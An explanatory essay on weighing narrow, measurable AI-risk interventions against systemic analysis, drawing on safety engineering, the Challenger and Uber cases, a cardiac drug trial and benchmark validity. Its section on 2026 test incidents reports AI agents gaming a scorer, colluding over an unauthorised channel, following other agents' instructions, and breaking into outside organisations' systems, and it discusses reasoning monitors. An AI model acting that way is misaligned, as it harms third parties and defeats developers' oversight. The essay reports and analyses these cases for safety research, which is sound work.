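# Narrow measurable interventions and systemic analysis in responding to AI risks

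## Two ways of responding to AI risk

People who try to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) work in roughly two ways. Some pick one specific way an AI system could do harm and build a safeguard against it, and they can usually test within months whether it works. Others study why companies, governments and users keep making dangerous choices, and which rules or institutions would lead them to choose differently. Money and trained people are scarce, so funders, regulators and heads of research groups have to decide how much of each kind of work to support.

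Suppose an AI model can give an amateur enough help with virology to produce a dangerous pathogen. A narrow response is to build a classifier, a separate program that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. Its builders can test it on 1,000 requests that biologists judge dangerous and count how many get past. If 20 do, the miss rate is 2%. The builders can then retrain the classifier and repeat the test a week later.

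A systemic response to the same risk starts with why a company would release such a model before its safeguards are ready. Perhaps the staff want two more months to work on the classifier, but the managers expect a rival to launch in three weeks. A better classifier would not remove that pressure, and the company will face it again with its next model. A researcher might interview staff, compare the dates of safety tests and releases across frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), and work out whether a liability law or an agreement among rivals would make it easier for companies to wait. Her work would produce an explanation and perhaps a proposal, but would not itself block any harmful requests.

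### Four distinctions that people run together

A narrow intervention is an action aimed at one specific cause or pathway of harm, with a result that people can measure within months or a few years. Systemic analysis is the study of how incentives, institutions and interactions together produce a risk, and of where someone could change them. A study reduces no risk until somebody acts on it, so a fair comparison is between a narrow intervention, such as a classifier, and whatever change the study leads to. That comparison should account for the chance that nobody makes the change, and for the chance that developers never install the classifier or later switch it off.

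An intervention can be narrow, direct, measurable or technical, and these four properties don't always go together. They can seem to, because the classifier has all four, while a liability law is broad, indirect, hard to measure and institutional.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished narrow, or targeted, attempts to shape the very long-run future from broad ones in his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013). Targeted attempts aim at fairly specific effects, while broad ones rely on unforeseeable ripple effects. Preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted, and improving education for talented young people is broad. He saw the distinction as a spectrum, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between. In a talk from the same summer, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far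 future* (Beckstead, 2013), he described the choice as one between specific pivotal challenges and humanity's general capacity to cope with many possible ones. He acknowledged in the thesis that nobody knows where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie, because nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary good works reach or how positive they are.

Those examples differ both in how many causal steps separate an action from its benefit and in how many causal paths could lead to that benefit. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a "broad intervention" and what is a "narrow intervention"?*, a post on the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, proposed drawing each plan as a diagram of causes so that people could see which property they were arguing about. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps,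 and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. The forum's reference entry, *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, gives bed nets as a narrow example. They save lives in one way, by stopping mosquito bites, and in three steps (someone distributes the net, someone hangs it, and it protects the sleeper). Promoting peace could lower the risk of catastrophe through countless paths, each with many steps.

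Wiblin listed the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, among his broader examples, with general human empowerment as the goal. Bed nets are a narrow way to prevent malaria, but also a broad way to make people healthier and better able to solve their own problems. Whether an action is narrow therefore depends on the outcome being considered.

The number of steps in a plan and the number of paths to its goal affect its risk of failure differently. In the discussion under Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt was most suspicious of narrow, indirect plans, where one mistake anywhere in a long single chain can wipe out the whole benefit. For example, a chain of five steps, each with an 80% chance of working, succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With three independent chains of that kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Real paths are seldom independent,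 though. In Wiblin's example, lobbying over education policy may lead to many good effects, but they all depend on changing the law. Having many paths to better forecasting also doesn't help if better forecasting turns out to do harm.

How broad an intervention is doesn't determine whether its results can be measured. Wiblin lists prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, among the broader interventions, yet anyone can score their forecasts against what happened. The narrower list includes preventing a war between India and Pakistan, but if no war breaks out, nobody can tell whether the effort prevented one. AI work includes both kinds of case. A regulator who requires developers to finish safety tests before release can count the days between test and launch. A researcher who wants to stop future models from concealing dangerous abilities has a narrow target, but can't report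 a success rate as long as nobody knows what a model conceals. A funder should not assume that such a project is measurable because it is narrow.

| Measure | Paths to the benefit | Steps | Measurable soon? | Technical or institutional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier against weapons requests | One | Few | Yes, by miss rate | Technical |
| Rule that safety tests come before release | Many | Several | Partly, by dates of test and release | Institutional |
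| Prediction markets | Many | Many | Partly, by accuracy of forecasts | Institutional |
| Preventing one particular war | One | Several | No | Institutional |
| Stopping future models from concealing abilities | One | Several | Not yet | Technical |

The "Partly" entry in the table leaves out a lot. A score for forecasts measures an early step in the chain, but not whether any government will use the forecasts.

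### Accident, misuse and structure

Another classification sorts the risks themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Faking a voice to commit fraud is misuse, while a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting something is an accident. They objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. They wanted analysts to add structural causes, which lie in the environment and incentives people face when making choices, such as competition, rather than in one faulty model or one bad actor.

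One can test whether a single person's behavior explains a harm by imagining that the person had behaved better. If the harm would then probably not have happened, their behavior explains it, unless somebody else in the same position would have done much the same, in which case the position is the explanation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking which event set it off.

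Their main case is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, so better vision software would not have helped. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

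The case is strong evidence that a purely technical diagnosis can miss the cause, but weaker evidence for a broad remedy. A rule that test cars must drive with the emergency braking system switched on would be narrow, and an inspector could check it quickly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's answer is that the same pressures had produced several dangerous trade-offs and would keep producing them until somebody changed the pressures. How much weight that answer deserves depends on how many other opportunities there were to compromise safety, which one crash cannot show.

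AI also affects structure in turn. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even when its motives are defensive and every AI system works as its designers intended. The risk of escalation can therefore arise without any initial accident or misuse.

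In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author advise against treating structure as a third category of AI risk beside accidents and misuse, and asking what share of the risk falls into it. They regard structure as a way of looking at any risk, including risks that also count as accidents or misuse. One of them later wrote in the comments that when things go wrong, the reason can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. All three are present in the biological weapons example, where someone wants to do harm, a safeguard fails to catch him, and a company released the model early because a rival was about to release its own. On this view, someone choosing a response can usefully ask how much a change in the developers' incentives would lower the risk compared with a better classifier, but not whether the risk is structural.

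The AI researcher David Krueger made a harsher complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where x-risk means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He argued that "accident" makes a painfully obvious danger sound unforeseeable and that "misuse" suggests a villain, when most of the people involved are merely willing to accept some risk to the world for a large private gain. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that "structural" may excuse people more than "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a problem structural suggests that nobody is to blame. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Both worries seem right, and they are better handled by a finer scale that lawyers use, which a commenter described on the post by Whittlestone and her co-author.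 It places known side effects, recklessness and negligence between intent and pure accident, so an analyst can describe the pressure on a company and still say that its managers were reckless.

### An older argument about planning

Political theorists had a version of this dispute long before AI risk was a concern. Writing against totalitarian planning in the 1940s, Karl Popper contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time to address a concrete problem such as unemployment, observes the results and adjusts. Someone who changes many institutions at once cannot tell which change had which effect, and so cannot learn from mistakes.

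The economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom made a related case about ordinary officials. *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. A comprehensive planner would rank every relevant value, list every possible policy, up to the abolition of all prices and markets, and calculate which policy served those values best. A more realistic administrator would aim to keep prices level, compromise a little for the sake of employment, and ignore most other values for the time being. Lindblom thought officials could use the comprehensive method only on very simple problems. According to the encyclopedia article *Incrementalism*, they instead compare marginal changes to existing policy.

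Popper and Lindblom support narrow technical work less than its defenders might hope. Popper's engineer reforms institutions, so a systemic analyst who recommends one reporting rule, to be tried for two years and then revised, is following Popper's advice. His objection applies only to an analyst who wants to redesign the whole AI industry from a single plan. Lindblom's method needs an existing policy worth adjusting, and a new technology may not have one. Trial and error also works only when people survive the errors.

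Popper argued that because the future is unknown, reformers should take small, specific steps. But the same ignorance can count against targeted work. Defenders of broad work argue that people should build general capacity, since past generations would have guessed wrong about the specific problems to come. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that today's technological dangers make the past a poor guide.

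### Outcome, proxy, validity, feedback

People have to notice a mistake to learn from it, and that usually takes measurement. The outcome is the harm or benefit that people ultimately care about. In the weapons example, the outcome is the number of people hurt in attacks that an AI model made possible. Nobody can responsibly wait for that number, so the classifier's builders measure the miss rate instead. The miss rate is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the outcome because it is easier or quicker to observe.

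Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects what people take it to measure. The miss rate may have low validity even when every count is correct, because biologists wrote the 1,000 test requests, and a real attacker might split his question into harmless-looking pieces or use another company's model. Feedback is information about the effect of an action that arrives in time to change the next action. The builders get feedback on the miss rate every week, but they will get none on attacks if, as they hope, no attacks happen. Proxies also tend to track outcomes less closely once rewards depend on them, which economists call Goodhart's law.

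A test can also lack validity because it covers too little of the world. A model-level evaluation tests an AI model by itself, apart from the organisations, tools and people around it. A sociotechnical system is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and use it. The difference mattered in the Uber crash. The car detected the victim in time, so its detection software would have scored well in a test on that same scene. The failure was in the arrangement of people and pressures that had left the brake off.

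### The case for each

The main advantage of narrow interventions is that people can find out when they are wrong. Few steps separate the intervention from its result, one company or agency can often act without waiting for the rest, and a disappointing result can end a project before it has used up ten years of funding. Because proof is easier to get for direct and narrow work, Cotton-Barratt wanted to hold such work to a higher standard of proof. Failing to test a classifier is much harder to excuse than failing to test a theory of competition between states.

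The case for systemic analysis is strongest when fixing any one cause would leave the risk in place. Even if one developer blocks every dangerous request, its rivals still face pressure to release early, and so does the developer with its next model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes people towards risky action, coordinated behaviour change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Some feared harms may not come from a single faulty model that could be fixed. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions.

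Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that such coordination requires a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing those who cross them. Even then, success is not certain. The monitoring is narrow technical work, so a funder who paid only for systemic analysis would not be funding one of the tools needed to carry out its recommendations.

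Someone choosing between actual proposals can answer the questions below in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones pointless.

1. By what steps would the action reduce the harm, and how likely is each step to work?
2. Does the quantity that people plan to measure track that harm?
3. Will information about the effect come back soon enough, and clearly enough, to correct mistakes?
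4. How will people and AI models adapt once the measure has consequences for them?
5. If the action succeeds, how will competitors, users and governments respond?
6. Where the case rests on a claim about incentives or institutions, what evidence would show the claim to be false?
7. What should one do now, while some of these answers are missing?
8. How much money, and how many people, should go to each kind of work?

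## Tracing how an intervention would reduce the risk

Comparing projects requires knowing how each one would reduce harm. This means writing out the steps from the intervention to the outcome, then asking how much of the risk passes through the step where the intervention acts. For the classifier in the weapons example, the steps might be: someone who wants to make a pathogen asks an AI model for help, the classifier blocks the request, the person finds no equally good help elsewhere, and they give up or fail. The classifier's miss rate measures only how often the blocking step fails.

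### The ceiling on any one intervention

Suppose a pathway carries a fraction f of the total risk, and an intervention removes a fraction e of the risk on that pathway. Total risk then falls by f × e. With f = 0.2 and e = 0.9, that is 18%. Even a perfect intervention would reduce total risk by only 20%, because the reduction cannot exceed f however much the measured result improves. If the classifier's builders spend a year raising e from 0.9 to 0.99, they remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk on their pathway, but total risk falls by only another 1.8 percentage points. A measure that removes just 40% of the risk on a pathway with f = 0.5 reduces total risk by as much as a perfect classifier would.

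An 18% reduction may still be well worth funding if the total risk is large and the classifier is cheap. But people usually know e much better than f, because the builders can test a classifier on 1,000 requests, while nobody can observe which future attacks an AI model will help with. If reasonable guesses for f run from 0.05 to 0.5 and e is 0.9, the reduction could be anywhere from 4.5% to 45%, and a more precise value of e barely narrows that range. A funder would then learn more from a month studying f than from another month of testing the classifier.

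The value of e should also include only harm that stays prevented, since a blocked attacker may turn to another company's model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step in a pathway can lower the risk from that pathway, but that analysts must examine alternative routes before making claims about overall risk.

The shares of risk that different interventions act on can overlap, so they need not add up to 100%. Suppose that every attack on the pathway requires both advice from an AI model and synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. A classifier and a screening rule for DNA orders then both act on the whole pathway, so f is 0.2 for each. If each stops 90% of attacks and they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, and together they cut total risk by 19.8%. Adding their separate reductions of 18% each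 would wrongly give 36%.

### How safety engineers draw the map

An estimate of f can't be more reliable than the map of pathways it is based on. Engineers have long drawn such maps by identifying which parts could break. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one bad event, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failed parts and human errors that could cause it. The analyst can then calculate the probability of the event from the probability of each failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large application of this method in 1975.

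*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that such methods suit AI badly. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of its design, and only a design change removes the fault. A system can also do harm while meeting its specification. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car must get into the right lane before a turn. A safety requirement would add that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake or swerve sharply.

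The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It assumes that accidents happen when the people and machines that control a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. For example, an analyst could apply it to an imaginary hospital where an AI model suggests medicines and a nurse approves or rejects each suggestion.

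The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case the injury or death of a patient. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. A patient taking two conflicting medicines is a hazard, even though many such patients come to no harm. A patient going without an urgent medicine is another. The analysts then turn each hazard into a rule the system must enforce, for example that no patient may receive conflicting medicines.

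Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The nurse controls what the pharmacy dispenses. Managers control how many suggestions she has to check in an hour, and the supplier controls which version of the model she gets. Information about allergies and test results should reach the nurse, and reports of near misses should reach the managers and the supplier. The most useful discovery at this stage may be that some information is missing, for example if the supplier never hears which suggestions nurses reject.

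The analysts then ask how each instruction in the diagram could create a hazard. They use STPA's four checks, applied here to the nurse's decision.

| What goes wrong with the action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | The nurse does not approve an urgent antibiotic |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | She approves a medicine that conflicts with another |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | She approves a dose before the kidney test is back |
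| It stops too soon or lasts too long | She keeps renewing a painkiller that the patient should have stopped |

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which are reasons a sensible person would take the unsafe action. The nurse might approve a conflicting medicine because the patient's record omits a prescription from another clinic. Or managers may have cut staff after buying the system, so she has twenty seconds to review each suggestion. Or the supplier may have updated the model overnight, and it now makes a kind of mistake she has never had to look for. A more accurate model would help in the last case but would do little about the missing prescription.

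STPA doesn't produce probabilities. The hospital would know that missing prescriptions can injure patients, but not whether they account for 5% or 50% of injuries. To find out, it would have to count cases, perhaps by reviewing its past medication errors.

### Does safety belong to the whole system?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this way of thinking to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system. (AUC is a common score for how well a classifier tells two classes apart.) Engineers can verify that a component meets its specification, but the specification assumes certain conditions of use, and components that all work correctly can still interact in ways nobody foresaw. A model's scores for bias, robustness or alignment (how far it behaves as people intend) describe only one component, so Kroll and colleagues regard good scores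 as necessary but not sufficient to show that a deployed system is safe. Even a good test does not protect people if managers routinely release products that fail it.

The opening case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. At a televised hearing, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated how a rubber O-ring, a seal in the booster rockets, would fail in the cold. But a few engineers had already warned repeatedly against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, and pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what had happened over the preceding years the "normalization of deviance". People saw signs of trouble, nothing terrible followed, and they came to regard the trouble as normal.

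One reply is that an analyst can always add another layer of causes to a map like this, and the outer layers are usually harder to change. A crowded flight schedule influenced the launch decision, and promises about how often and how cheaply the shuttle would fly had led to that schedule. Where the analyst stops also affects the remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash suggests a rule about emergency brakes. Kroll and colleagues use the same crash to show how blame falls on the safety driver, which suggests that companies should stop relying on a bored human as the backup.

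A partial answer is to stop extending the map when another layer wouldn't change the decision. The hospital's analysts should include staffing, because managers can alter it, and can probably leave out the national shortage of nurses. They may still miss important scenarios.

Another reply is that the faulty component is often the cheapest thing to fix. NASA redesigned the joint that contained the O-rings, and the joint never caused the loss of another shuttle. In 2003, NASA lost Columbia after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to accept it. The accident investigation board found organisational causes that closely resembled those behind Challenger. The redesign had permanently fixed the joint, but the habit of accepting warning signs remained and led to disaster through a different part. Two accidents are a small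 sample, but they suggest making the cheap repair at once without assuming that it has fixed the organisational causes.

Kroll and colleagues accept that technical repairs are useful. Their evidence for organisational causes is limited because they mostly chose cases that ended in disaster. Many organisations hurry and discourage bad news without having a disaster, so the cases can't show what share of the risk comes from these habits. They also warn that an organisation can't install a safety culture the way it installs software. So f for an organisation's habits may be large while e for any particular attempt to change them is small or unknown.

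The most practical example Kroll and colleagues give is a fairly narrow rule used at large internet companies. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and when a product exceeds the limit, its developers have to delay new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but an investigation follows. These companies have their own reasons to avoid downtime, but where safety goes against a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

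### The AI test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

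METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, to get past a check that OpenAI had never included.

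The models were part of the cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had reinforced a tendency to earn high scores by means the task-setters never intended. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One paused over whether it had permission to act on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent told it to go. Some agents refused to take part.

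The 93% shows that agents with unsolved tasks dominated the discussion, but treating it as a value of f would be a mistake. If OpenAI had removed those tasks beforehand, agents stuck on tasks that were merely hard might have behaved the same way.

Other causes lay in how the test was configured. Wijk and colleagues found that a software service the agents shared did not isolate its users from one another, and that an oversight by the test's makers had given many of the agents impossible tasks. OpenAI had also run the test with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, running the models with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Taken at face value, that puts e above 0.99 on this pathway. But developers run such tests without the usual safeguards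 to learn what the bare model can do, so they can't simply turn them all on. Monitoring conflicts less with that purpose. OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the organisation had also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access, as well as messages between agents. The leaders responsible for handling a security incident in early July did not know how significant those findings were. Their staff closed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed. An STPA analyst would have looked for a missing feedback path like this one, from the people who saw the behaviour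 to the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who may halt a run.

The attack depended on models willing to cheat, a weak shared service, an absent monitor and a warning that was not passed on. Fixing any one of these might have prevented it, much as either the classifier or the DNA screening could stop an attack in the earlier example. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages between the models and the configuration. It is more useful to ask which fix would take few resources and also work against an incident that unfolds differently. Based on OpenAI's evidence, running the monitor on every such test is a strong candidate.

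Breaches by models from Anthropic, another frontier developer, began with a simpler mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of outside organisations, three organisations in all. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, provided the environments for these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did.

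The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it could not identify a single root cause and acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The models therefore play a larger part in the later explanation than in the first.

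A separate case supports the revision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute had given it access deliberately, correcting a mistaken setting could not have prevented those actions.

Irregular's role in these incidents shows how developers can share a risk by using the same tester. When one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in another company's service, Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.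 The firm replied that the problem involved no sophisticated attack and that no issues remained open. A developer that improved its own model would have protected only its own tests, while a check by Irregular that test machines could not reach the internet would have protected every client whose tests were supposed to run offline. This check is a very narrow intervention, but an analyst who looked at one model at a time would have had no reason to suggest it.

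The evidence about incentives is the thinnest. Companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that involves a supplier's settings. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office objected that the earliest breach had gone undetected for about three months and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was outside the investigators' scope. Independent people have therefore checked how the agents behaved, but much of the account of the safeguards and missed warnings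 relies on what OpenAI reported.

OpenAI's post does not explain why the monitor was not running. Competition may have led staff to skip it, but neither that post nor Anthropic's July account offers the kind of evidence that investigators had of engineers' motives in the Uber case. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to how companies train and deploy their models.

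### What risk models can and cannot quantify

Some researchers try to put numbers on the whole map. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reviews these attempts, drawing partly on a workshop with 22 experts. In one method, modellers choose a set of scenarios, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of target. For each scenario, they estimate how often someone tries, how likely the whole chain of steps is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They take baseline values from historical data, then ask experts how far an AI model's test scores should change each estimate. A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the expected yearly damage. Researchers have applied the method to cyberattacks that use AI.

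A risk model that breaks an attack into steps can help analysts find the step most likely to fail, and so where a safeguard might do the most good. It can also help them rank interventions. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank two measures in the same order, which may be all a funder needs. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk is below some limit also needs the absolute figure to be accurate.

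That figure is unreliable, partly because most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single underlying ability decides all five. Estimating the correlations properly is laborious, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

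Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but no one can check the totals from AI risk models this way because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Modellers can vary their assumptions and see whether the ranking of interventions changes. This tests how much the ranking depends on those assumptions, but not whether the model is correct. Most models also describe a single point in time, so they leave out how attackers and defenders adapt.

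The models also leave out scenarios. Jackson and colleagues know of no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is complete enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have detailed catalogues of attacks. They conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A total that is too low distorts the ceiling arithmetic by making the share of any modelled pathway look too high. For example, if a model puts the expected yearly damage from one pathway at $2 billion and the total at $10 billion, f is 0.2, and an intervention with e = 0.9 removes 18% of the risk. If unmodelled scenarios bring the true total to $20 billion, f is only 0.1 and the intervention removes 9%. It prevents $1.8 billion of damage either way, provided that the estimate for the pathway is sound. A funder choosing between projects should therefore compare the damage each would prevent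 per dollar and give little weight to percentages of an unknown total.

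## Checking that the measure tracks the harm

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts kept producing extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats very well. A portable recorder could count extra beats within a day, so doctors treated the count as a proxy for the risk of death and prescribed the drugs widely. Researchers then began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether patients who took such drugs lived longer.

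The researchers recruited heart attack survivors whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats fell by 80% or more went on to the main comparison. They were then randomly assigned either to stay on the drug that had reduced their extra beats or to take a placebo. Every patient who received a drug in the main comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy.

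In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving both drugs because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. Echt and colleagues published the final count in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death, but they were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs also slowed the electrical signals in the heart, which probably set off fatal rhythms in some patients. Nobody could have detected that effect by counting extra beats.

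Medical researchers now require more than a correlation before they accept a surrogate endpoint, their term for a proxy in a trial. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, a condition few surrogates can meet. A more practical check is to collect many randomised trials and see whether the treatments that moved the surrogate most also moved the outcome most. Blood pressure does well on this check, since several kinds of drug that lower it also prevent strokes. But a surrogate that works for one disease and one type of drug may fail for another.

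The US Food and Drug Administration has a lower standard for drugs for serious diseases with few treatments. It can approve such a drug based on its effect on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company then generally has to run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

In CAST, the count of extra beats could identify patients at higher risk, but it could not show whether the drugs helped them. The same distinction matters for AI. A customer choosing among finished models needs only a score that tends to be higher for safer models, but a developer judging a new safeguard needs to know that safeguards which raise the score also reduce harm.

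### Three kinds of validity

Validity in the sense used so far is more fully called construct validity, and refusal rates illustrate how it can fail. On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety evaluations. Business Standard reported that the paper describes a model that refuses every question about suicide or self-harm. Such a model may do well on a test that counts refusals, but a person with suicidal thoughts may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Training a model to refuse more of these questions could therefore raise its safety score and leave some users worse off, much as happened with the heart drugs. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

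Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests of the same concept agree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models' results on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. StrongREJECT consists of forbidden requests, which the researchers wrapped in jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The study uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. Across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. This suggests that both tests reflect a willingness to help with harmful requests, but it is not evidence that either measures safety in general.

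Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test stays distinct from tests of other concepts. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is weak in this respect. One item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15. Developers often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a commercial model, so an improvement in reasoning may be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

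### How AI safety benchmarks perform

Most safety benchmarks don't come with the evidence users need to judge their validity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 79 (38%) grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 143 (68%), the model responds to a single isolated message. The share of tests passed was the main or only measure of safety in 79% of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

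A test that uses one message can miss harm that develops over a conversation. In an example from Anthropic's paper, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

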